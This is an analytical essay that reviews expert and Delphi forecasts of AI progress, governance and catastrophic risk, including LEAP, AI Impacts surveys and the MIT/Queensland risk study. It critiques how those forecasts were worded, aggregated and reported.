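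This result is strange compared with the older Delphi experiments, in which people moved quickly towards the group's median after seeing little more than a few numbers. The tournament's participants had much better reasons to change their minds and mostly didn't. Perhaps people with strong views on AI are harder to move than students guessing the number of telephones in Africa. Or much of the convergence in ordinary panels may come from conformity, as Sackman thought, and may disappear once each side has colleagues who share its view. We can't tell which explanation is right from the tournament because it had no comparison group that saw only the numbers.

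The tournament resembles the IDEA protocol more than a classical Delphi because its participants argued with one another in teams instead of receiving one anonymous summary from a facilitator.

Nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's shorter-range questions have come due. In September 2025 the institute published a paper comparing those forecasts with the results. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The participants had given these outcomes the following average probabilities:

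| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups greatly underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000 using the superforecasters' average probabilities and about one in 500 using the experts'.

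But the same improvements in language models raised all four scores, so anyone who underestimated those improvements would get every question wrong. The results are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. They also don't show that a 0.38% probability of extinction is too low, because someone could underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everybody.

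### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The same institute now runs a monthly survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and specialists in AI policy. They give numerical forecasts with written explanations, which totaled 1.7 million words in the first three surveys.

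LEAP shares some features with a Delphi study. The organisers once asked panelists to list the cognitive limitations of AI, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for a later survey, much as a facilitator does after the first round of a classical Delphi. But the monthly surveys mostly cover new subjects, and panelists aren't given the group's median and reasons so that they can revise the same forecast. LEAP is therefore a repeated survey of a fixed panel, and its record can't show whether a Delphi's feedback would have helped.

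One of the panel's first scoreable forecasts went wrong almost immediately. In November and December 2025, the panel predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made up of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on an earlier set of problems from the third quarter of 2025, reaching the 2030 forecast nearly five years early. The institute says this score counts, so the final result for 2026 will be at least 33% even if models do worse on later sets.

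The error looks larger as a percentage than as a number of problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points and a forecast of 14% means about two correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved five. When the panel made its forecast, the four leading models had each solved one problem, though together they had solved three different ones. The experts expected improvement, but their forecast was about three problems too low. One test with 15 problems is enough to show that this forecast was too low, but not how far off the experts usually are.

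Experts also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. In 2025 only 23% of LEAP's experts predicted that AI would master it by the end of 2030. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, the research organisation that developed and runs FrontierMath, had declared that tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected and shortened the problem set in the meantime, so the test was not quite the one the panel had in mind, but those changes can't explain why AI reached this score more than four years before the end of 2030.

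Most of LEAP's other questions are about the economy and won't resolve for years. The median expert expects the largest kind of data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, and expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. The panel's underestimate on a programming test doesn't justify raising all of these forecasts. Companies still have to buy the software, train their staff and find electricity, and they won't necessarily do so faster because a model got better at mathematics.

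### What a 23% chance of "rapid progress" meant

One LEAP result was initially reported as meaning something different from what the questionnaire had asked. Panelists read three descriptions of the world in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario.

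Panelists had to suppose that LEAP's panel would vote in December 2030 on which of three scenarios best matched reality, and predict the percentage of votes each would get. Readers pointed out that these predictions don't give the chance of a scenario coming true, because a predicted share of votes is not a probability and a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true in full.

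Suppose one expert is sure that 23 out of 100 panelists will vote for "rapid", because a minority always holds that view. This expert thinks there is no chance that "rapid" will win. A second expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so obvious that everyone votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both predict an average vote of 23% for "rapid".

The probability of "rapid" winning could be even higher, because with three options it needs only slightly more than a third of the votes to come first. If it gets that share with probability p and otherwise gets no votes, its average share is about p/3, which equals 23% when p is nearly 69%. The published 23% is therefore compatible with any chance of a "rapid" win between zero and nearly 69%. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose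 the scenario.

No official body will announce whether 2030 was a year of rapid progress, so it was sensible to have a vote of the panel decide the result. But this means panelists are forecasting one another's opinions, which may differ from what happens in the world.

The panel's latest dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) should also be read with care. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

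A newspaper could easily misreport this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". An expert who gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it does, is giving a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so that expert's unconditional median would be later. Multiplying a whole panel's medians is less exact, but the panel's unconditional median would also be later.

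### One-off surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted dates for human-level AI come from AI Impacts, a research group in California that has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Its surveys have a single round and are far larger than most Delphi panels, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023.

Some of the 2016 forecasts can now be checked. The researchers expected AI to translate languages about as well as an amateur by 2024, which was reasonable, and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT was doing that well enough to alarm schools within weeks of its release in November 2022. The researchers also expected AI to drive a truck by 2027 and write a bestseller by 2049. They were more accurate than the 1964 panel, but the forecasts that can be checked so far covered only eight or ten years.

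Experts' longer-range forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the 69-year gap comes mostly from the wording.

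The dates have also moved suddenly. The forecast for all tasks was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but 2047 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. That 13-year change may well be justified, but if so, the 2016 and 2022 forecasts were much less reliable than their agreement suggested.

A Delphi panel might handle questions like these better than a one-off survey, which reports both dates and leaves readers to choose between them. If panelists saw the answers about tasks and occupations side by side, someone would surely notice the contradiction. Their rationales might also show whether people answering the question about occupations were thinking of nurses and priests or of a later stage of the same process.

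### Poor forecasts or loose questions?

One defence of the panels is that their questions were too vague to answer correctly. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and that they had asked for a single date for gradual changes. For example, one item asked about automatic decisions in planning. Computers were already calculating the best output for oil refineries in the 1960s, but no country has let a machine decide its national plan, so one judge could say the event happened early and another that the forecast was wrong. *Delphi Critique* also attributes ambiguous Delphi results to vague questions.

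Forecasts made outside panels can also be vague. Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, had judges assess 100 technology forecasts from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000*. The judges found that about 45% had come true, but many of the forecasts were hard to assess. According to the evaluation, nobody knows how likely informed people in the 1960s would have thought each invention. Whether 45% is a good score depends on how surprising the forecasts were at the time, and the same is true of the success rates of the Japanese surveys.

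However, the worst errors in this record came from the clearest questions, so loose wording can't explain them. The 1964 panel's IQ test question specified a score and explained what "comprehends" meant, but the forecast was still more than 30 years too early. MATH and LiveCodeBench Pro give scores that anyone can check, and the experts' forecasts were too low on both. Clearer wording makes errors easier to see, but on this evidence it doesn't make forecasts more accurate.

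Governments want to know whether AI has transformed scientific research, but that is much harder to settle than a precise question such as whether a model solved five problems out of 15. Panels therefore have a growing record on test scores and almost none on AI's consequences. Their recent underestimates are a good reason to expect the next test scores to beat the median forecast, but a much weaker reason to change a forecast date for mass unemployment. The 1964 panel's forecast that automation would displace a quarter of the workforce within 15 years shows the risk of assuming that changes in employment will follow directly from capabilities.

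No one knows whether a real Delphi would have improved the recent forecasts, because these panels never had a chance to revise their answers that way. They did have disagreements that a Delphi could have used. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. A facilitator following Helmer's rules would have asked those superforecasters for their reasons and sent them to everyone else before the panel answered again.

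## What have recent Delphi studies said about AI's development and governance?

Two recent expert panels expected AI to develop faster than governments can regulate it. Panels disagree much more about jobs. In 2024, experts in a UK government study expected AI to automate some tasks within jobs rather than whole jobs. That year, a researcher at a Swiss business school reported a 90% probability that AI would push unemployment to 40–50%.

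Researchers have published many Delphi studies on AI, and Alon and three co-authors reviewed recent ones in *Futures* in 2025. Most Delphi panels on AI have considered how a single industry or profession will use it. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, mention studies of pathology, car factories and academic integrity at universities. In 2024 they ran a Delphi study on how to govern AI itself, and they knew of very few others, if any.

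### What European experts wanted and what they expected

The panel for this policy Delphi had 29 Europeans who work on AI policy: ten from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine academics, seven policymakers from EU institutions and three people from industry. Many questions concerned the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law that puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI, and the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce it.

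In the first round, 22 of the experts rated eight statements about the future for likelihood, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and desirability, from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable). A score of 3 was neutral.

| Statement | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up in the next ten years | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful agency within five years | 3.2 | 3.9 |
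| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems become a core part of the EU's approach | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Robust global governance of AI exists by the end of the decade | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| The EU sets up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger, more capable models in the next few years | 2.7 | 3.3 |
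| EU regulation drives companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The six developments that the panel wanted on average all scored lower for likelihood than for desirability. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability-probability gap, and conclude that the experts saw citizen participation and international governance as "most improbable". That conclusion is too strong, because the panel was unsure whether either would happen. Both averaged just under 3 for likelihood, the median expert answered "neutral" to each, and two other statements scored lower.

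The researchers also treat a low likelihood score as a sign that a policy isn't feasible, although the experts rated only how likely it was. The EU could probably set up a citizen panel on AI within a year if it wanted to, so an expert who thinks it won't may doubt politicians' interest rather than their ability. A reformer would need to know which of these the expert doubts.

One of the study's ranking questions ended close to a five-way tie. Twenty-one experts ranked five priorities for AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5, and the priorities' ranks added up to 59, 63, 63, 64 and 66. Equally popular priorities would each have totalled 63 (21 × 3), and if everyone had ranked at random, each total would have had a standard deviation of √(21 × 2), or about 6.5. Citizen participation came last, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts who are forced to choose put technical regulation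 ahead of democratic input. But citizen participation could easily have come first with a slightly different panel.

In the first round, 81% of the experts thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments, and in the second round, 80% rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation. They were most divided over the value of a new international scientific body for AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel or the physics laboratory CERN. They also split over whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced systems, with slightly more against than for.

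The written comments help to explain that split. The experts gave similar numerical ratings of AI's risks, but some were thinking of concentrated corporate power, disinformation and discrimination over the next few years, and others of long-term threats to human survival. A median would not have shown this difference, so the comments were probably the most useful part of the study.

### Can a law outlast the technology it regulates?

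EU legislators want the AI Act to stay useful as AI changes. One method is technology neutrality, which means regulating what a technology does instead of naming particular techniques. Another is the regulatory sandbox, where companies test products under supervision before they have to comply fully with the law.

In the second round, 18 experts rated six ways to keep the Act up to date. Giving enforcement authorities sufficient resources scored highest, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. Updating the Act through secondary legislation scored 3.9, a technology-neutral definition of AI scored 3.6, and sandboxes came last with 3.4. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends less on its technical details or scope than on politicians' commitment to paying for enforcement and updating the rules.

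The experts' comments offer some support for this, as several were complaints about weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law. But the experts could vote for more resources without giving anything up, and well-funded authorities are useful under almost any law. One panelist also recalled that legislators had to add separate provisions for general-purpose models because the Act's original risk categories didn't suit them well, a problem that more enforcement funding would not have fixed.

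The panel's emphasis on enforcement has become more relevant since then. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so even well-funded authorities can't enforce them before those dates.

A different panel might have wanted different policies. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and Hatzakis, 2023) reports a three-stage Delphi that ended without a clear consensus. According to Ojanen and colleagues, formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the measures its panel supported least. The two studies also asked different questions, so the choice of panel may not fully explain the difference in results, but neither result can safely be quoted as what experts in general want.

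### The Millennium Project's panels on AGI

The Millennium Project, an international network for futures research, has asked how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone builds it. According to its *Future AI* (2026), the project first collected the views of 55 "AGI leaders" from the United States, China, Europe, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. It then ran a real-time Delphi, open until the end of 2023, with 335 participants from 65 countries.

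The Millennium Project published the results in *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which covers 41 potential requirements for governing AGI globally and five models for a supranational governing body. These give people drafting a treaty plenty to consider, but they aren't forecasts, because a requirement such as independent inspection, however wise, can't turn out to be true or false as a predicted date can.

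The Millennium Project also has its own view of AGI governance. Its *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* warns that governance will fail if only a small circle of experts and powerful states design it. That is a reasonable argument for recruiting participants in 65 countries. But people who think AGI is a distraction, or that governments should leave it alone, may be less willing to take part, and recruiting in more countries won't solve that problem.

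A second real-time Delphi, open until 31 December 2026, is about how to make AGI more likely to strengthen social coherence than to weaken it by 2035. Di Berardo (2026) explains in *Deadline extended* that a coherent world needs enough of a common narrative for people to feel that they belong to the same humanity, but doesn't need uniformity. AI researchers, futurists, philosophers and social scientists can apply to join by sending a paragraph about their work.

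The organisers will turn the answers into alternative scenarios for national workshops, where participants will recommend strategies. Panels in further real-time Delphis will then assess how well those strategies might work. This is a sensible use of the method because the later panels can criticise specific proposals instead of starting from scratch.

Participants may find the question hard to answer because it largely assumes that AGI will arrive. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050, even assuming that it arrives this century, although the definition was demanding. Someone who doubts that AGI will exist by 2035 has to imagine that it does and then judge its effects on society. If the organisers don't separate those two judgments, they won't be able to tell whether a pessimistic answer is about AGI or about the date.

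### Will AI take over tasks or jobs?

The UK government's study, *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026), examined the skills that people will need over the next ten years. Beginning in February 2024, 22 AI specialists from universities, technology companies, banks, trade unions and other organisations gave hour-long interviews, from which researchers at the polling company Ipsos drew up a list of issues. In a follow-up survey that April and May, 18 of the specialists rated how urgently each issue needed government action and how likely various developments were.

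The experts agreed that the skills needed by people who build AI would change a lot, partly because AI would automate some programming and engineering work. They expected less change for everyone else, with office workers affected more than manual or service workers. They thought AI would mostly take over particular tasks for now, leaving people to ask good questions and check the answers.

The experts thought the British public understood AI poorly, and most expected this understanding to improve significantly within ten years. Some were less sure, because people need to know less about a tool as it becomes easier to use. They also feared that AI would widen the gap between people with good digital skills and those without, although one expert compared free AI tools to a public library. They disagreed about whether technical skills would lose value, and whether people should learn to recognise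 AI-generated material or rely on laws that require labels.

*Brace for Impact* (Gerlich, 2024) reports a 90% probability that automation will cause unemployment of 40–50%, in scenarios that run from 2025 to 2040. For comparison, US unemployment peaked at about 25% in the Great Depression.

His panel had 30 senior specialists from organisations including Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the University of Cambridge. Their answers to open-ended questions in the first round produced more than 1,900 "sub-factors". The research team condensed these into themes and scenarios, which the experts evaluated in the second round. The experts could confirm or adjust their views in the third.

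Gerlich then used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities and counts how often each outcome occurs. These quantities included the rate of AI adoption, economic growth and the effects of regulation. He based their ranges on expert judgments, historical data and considerations specific to each scenario.

Gerlich doesn't explain how any of this produced the 90%. He doesn't report the experts' individual estimates, their median, the ranges he used in the simulation or the formula that turns AI adoption into unemployment. He writes that the third round yielded "agreed-upon probabilities" and that the simulation quantified the likelihood of different scenarios, so it isn't clear whether the 90% came from the experts or the simulation.

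This matters because a simulation can produce almost any probability if someone chooses suitable inputs. Suppose that AI eliminates between 55% and 65% of jobs, and that between 70% and 80% of the people who lose them find no other work. If every value in those ranges is equally likely, and unemployment is simply the product of the two shares, about 93% of runs give an unemployment rate between 40% and 50%. Now suppose that only 20% to 30% of those people stay out of work. Unemployment is then between 11% and 19.5%, and not a single run reaches 40%. The computer has done its arithmetic correctly both times, but everything depends on how many people find new work. (These figures are invented, and Gerlich's model may be quite different.)

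The other research he cites doesn't fill the gap. For example, he refers to a McKinsey estimate that AI could automate nearly a third of the activities in 60% of occupations. If those occupations employ about 60% of workers, that is roughly 20% of all work activities. Unemployment of 40–50% would require much more automation than McKinsey estimated, and very little new work for the people displaced.

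Other probabilities in the article are also hard to take literally. Gerlich gives a 100% probability that governments will fail to adapt their regulations to technological progress. Experts on the European panel broadly agreed, but only 36% called this "very likely", and a simulation with realistic uncertainty should rarely produce a probability of 100%. He also reports a 65% probability that pressures from unemployment "could lead" to more social unrest, but that statement could be true even if unrest never increased.

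The panel's published judgments therefore don't support the unemployment forecast, though mass unemployment is still possible. The British experts were mainly describing AI's near-term effects, and both groups could be right if AI automates tasks in the 2020s and whole occupations in the 2030s. But the 90% figure shouldn't be treated as a measured risk, because no one can check the calculation.

### Who answered, who left and what counted as agreement

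The three studies also differ in how much readers can learn about their panels:

| | European policy Delphi | UK skills study | Gerlich's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting panel | 22 (203 invited) | 22 | 30 |
| Took part again | 12 | 18 | No figure given |
| Same ratings repeated after feedback | No | No | Unclear |
| Rule for consensus | Over 60% on two neighbouring answers | None stated | None stated |

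Neither the European nor the British study was a full Delphi by the usual definition. The British interviews resemble the open first round of a classical Delphi, but the experts gave ratings only once, in the survey that followed. In the European study, the second questionnaire asked new questions and referred only to general findings from the first, and seven of the 19 people who answered it were new. Nobody can therefore tell whether any expert changed position or whether any changes were improvements.

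Ojanen and colleagues did this deliberately because they had too much first-round material to send back in full, wanted to move on to specific policies and thought newcomers would add more views. Those are fair reasons in a policy Delphi, but they effectively made the study two linked surveys. The 63% reported for returning experts is the share of second-round respondents who had taken part before. It is easy to misread as the share of the original 22 experts who came back, which was only 55%.

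Both industry experts from the first round left and one new one joined, so the panel had only one industry member when it voted against industry self-regulation in the second round. With several more people from AI companies, the vote could have been much closer than the 80% majority. The researchers acknowledge that the panel's make-up may have increased its faith in formal regulation.

Although the British panel included more employers and a trade union view, all its members were AI specialists. They are qualified to judge how programming will change, but have less obvious expertise in how long it takes to change the school curriculum. Some expected curriculum changes within ten years, while others thought they could take longer. Teachers and education officials would have been useful additions.

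The European study's consensus rule was generous. The researchers added up the two neighbouring answers with the largest combined share, one of which could be "neutral". A total above 60% counted as low consensus, above 70% as medium and above 80% as high. On restricting powerful models, 41% of the experts chose "unlikely" and 41% chose "neutral", which counted as high consensus. On whether the AI Act would be future-proof, 43% were neutral and 24% thought it likely, which counted as low consensus even though another 24% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. In a group this small, one person's answer changes a share by about five percentage points, which can move a result from one category to the next.

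### Could anyone score these forecasts?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it. Researchers need resolved forecasts to measure calibration. The Delphi studies above won't do much to relieve the shortage, because an expert who calls something "likely" might mean 60% or 90%, and researchers can't calculate a Brier score without guessing the probability.

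The outcomes are vague as well. At the end of the decade, one judge may consider a UN agreement on AI "robust" and another symbolic. A better question would be whether, by 31 December 2030, a treaty with binding limits on training AI models will be in force in at least 50 countries, including the United States and China. Experts could estimate the probability of this, and everyone would know the answer in January 2031.

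Ojanen and colleagues report that some of their panel's expectations have already proved correct, such as the absence of concrete safety restrictions on large models. But most of the panel had answered "neutral" or "unlikely" to the statement about such restrictions, and anyone who predicted no change would also have been right. The statement also didn't specify who would impose the restrictions, so judges could disagree about whether a company's voluntary pause counts.

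Slow publication is another problem. The British researchers finished their survey in May 2024, but the government did not publish the results until January 2026. One expert had said in an interview that within a year or less, people would lose whatever ability they still had to spot AI-generated material. This was one of the study's few short-term predictions, and its deadline passed before the public could read it.

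Gerlich's forecast is easier to score than most others because governments publish unemployment rates. He would still need to specify which countries he means and whether 40% must be reached in one year or sustained. If the rate doesn't reach 40%, a 90% forecast has a squared error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Finding out why the forecast failed would be harder. Gerlich offers supporting data on request, but he also writes that all responses are deleted after a year, so the experts' original answers are probably gone.

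## How likely did 272 experts judge catastrophic harm from AI?

Most of the experts above rated developments as "likely" or "unlikely" without giving probabilities. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked a much larger panel of 272 AI experts about 24 types of AI risk, including the probability that each would cause catastrophic harm within five years. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the average probability was above 10% for 18 of the 24. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

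These are high probabilities for a catastrophe by 2030, but the study's definition of "catastrophic" ranges from $100 billion in losses to human extinction, and a minority of very worried panelists could have raised the averages substantially.

### Who answered

The researchers emailed experts from their own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also posted a public self-nomination form and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited from the database or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey, which suggests that about 40% of the 272 experts came through the form or professional networks.

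To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk, and 228 of the 272 had both. The full group came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities. Twelve worked for governments and nine for companies that build the most advanced AI models.

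Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about, and on average each chose eight or nine of the 24. Lack of transparency in AI systems was chosen most often, by 163 panelists, and environmental harm least often, by 34. The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore comes from at most 120 people, not the 272 cited in headlines.

### What the researchers asked

The 24 risks come from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They range from toxic content and unfair discrimination to cyberattacks, unemployment and AI that pursues its own goals.

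For each risk, panelists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. A panelist who put 15 points on the top level was giving a 15% chance of catastrophic harm. The researchers defined every level for ten areas of harm, three of which are shown here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
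| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy or permanent authoritarian rule |

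Panelists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Each estimate assumes that its scenario happens, so an expert's overall forecast also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. An expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe under the first and 10% under the second, and gives each scenario a 50% chance, has an overall forecast of 15%.

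The researchers kept the second scenario vague to avoid anchoring panelists on a particular budget or policy. As a result, panelists imagined very different policies. One, writing about dangerous capabilities, listed controls on computing power and compulsory tests before release. Another, writing about people's loss of autonomy, thought of labels showing where content came from and screens offering users a choice.

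### Three rounds, but how much revision?

The panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds. Between rounds, panelists saw histograms of the ratings, one another's anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. An AI system wrote at least some of the summaries, so the study was an AI-assisted Delphi in a small way.

The paper doesn't report how much the answers changed, but some panelists did change their minds. After reading other people's comments, one changed their rating of schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems. Others wrote that they stood by their first answers. The researchers chose which comments to publish, partly for clarity and variety, so we can't tell from them how many panelists changed their answers.

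Panelists may have had only one chance to revise their probabilities. The supplement describes feedback on vulnerability in the second and third rounds, but on severity only in the third. The survey automatically filled in each person's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged. Even very stable answers would therefore be weak evidence that panelists had reconsidered them. Without figures for each round, readers can't tell whether a single-round survey would have produced the same 21.5%.

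### The probabilities

Saeri and colleagues singled out five risks with the highest average severity. For these they give the average probability of catastrophic harm under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval:

| Risk | Panelists with expertise | Business as usual | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
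| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, making five risks. The chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals fell from about 17% to 9%. Under business as usual, that chance was higher than for false information, but the risk isn't in the table because its average severity across all five levels was lower.

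The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws random samples from the panel's answers and measures how much their average varies. They show how much the result might change with a different set of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group.

The count of 18 is uncertain because some risks could fall on either side of the 10% line. The interval for false information extends below 10%, and Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a descriptive reference level and say that small changes in the definitions could push some risks across it. The estimate for environmental harm is even less certain because at most 34 people rated it. If their answers were as spread out as those on false information, a 95% interval around the 12% estimate would run from about 5% to 19%.

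The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, even with mitigations. That includes the risk to AI welfare, which the researchers left out of their main charts because the severity scale had no category for harm to AI and the experts interpreted the question differently.

The answer format may partly explain why no risk fell below 5%. When people divide 100 points among listed categories, they tend to lean towards an even split, which here would put 20 points on "catastrophic". A panelist who thinks the chance is 1% but moves a quarter of the way towards an even split would answer 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 5.75%. This tendency wouldn't explain an average as high as 21.5%.

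In another question, all the experts could choose their three biggest concerns from the full list of risks. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of them, concentration of power by 23.5%, and disinformation and influence by 22.1%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%.

### Does the average hide a split?

The paper gives means for the chance of catastrophe but no medians. Its data are public, so anyone can calculate them.

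The published intervals suggest that the experts' answers varied widely. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of panelists gives the standard deviation of their answers. For weapons and cyberattacks, this is (27.5 − 15.1) / 3.92 × √84, or about 29 percentage points. It would be about 26 points if a fifth of the 84 panelists had dropped out before the end. For comparison, eight answers of 5% and two of 80% would have a standard deviation of 30 points, a mean of 20% and a median of 5%.

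This doesn't prove that the median was 5%, because other patterns of answers have the same mean and standard deviation. But some panelists must have given answers far above the mean. If no answer had been above 42%, twice the mean, the standard deviation could not have been more than 21 points. The same calculation gives a standard deviation larger than the mean for all five risks in the table. Saeri and colleagues also write that the experts "diverge sharply" about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

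An average probability is easy to mistake for a share of the panel. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said in its headline that one in five scientists thought AI "could develop dangerous capabilities". That figure may come from the 21.5% average probability, or from the 21.6% of experts who put dangerous capabilities among their three biggest concerns. Neither percentage implies that the other four-fifths of the experts think AI couldn't develop them.

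### What counts as a catastrophe?

TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* calls the threshold for catastrophe "deliberately high". It is high for deaths but much less so for money, because $100 billion spread over five years is $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of the world's economic output.

In anonymous comments, one or more panelists claimed that AI had already passed this threshold, with current losses involving AI above $20 billion a year for fraud and also for cyberattacks. Anyone who believed this and followed the definitions should have given a probability close to 100%. The very high answers may therefore include some from people thinking about online scams as well as some from people expecting a biological attack.

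Another panelist pointed out that if AI put a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion. That would count as catastrophic even if everyone else were better off. The question didn't specify whether to subtract AI's benefits or compare AI with what people would otherwise have used. One expert gave the example of a statistical estimate of kidney function that works less well for some patients, so fewer of them get transplants. If the alternative for those patients was no test at all, it is unclear how much harm the estimate has done.

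The thresholds also treat very different losses as equal. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths equal a loss of over $10 trillion, at least 100 times the financial threshold. The researchers first set this threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. They left a gap in the scale, so a panelist who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct level to choose.

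Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one area of harm over others, and that the levels of harm may not be equivalent between areas. The 21.5% therefore can't be read as the chance that AI kills a million people. Panelists may have based their estimates mostly on deaths, mostly on money, or on a mixture that differed from one panelist to the next. Asking for a separate probability of a million deaths would have made the result much more useful.

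### Can 18 such risks be added up?

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against reading their results as showing that it is high, because the outcomes are likely to be correlated. If 18 catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). Very few people who study AI would accept that number for the next five years.

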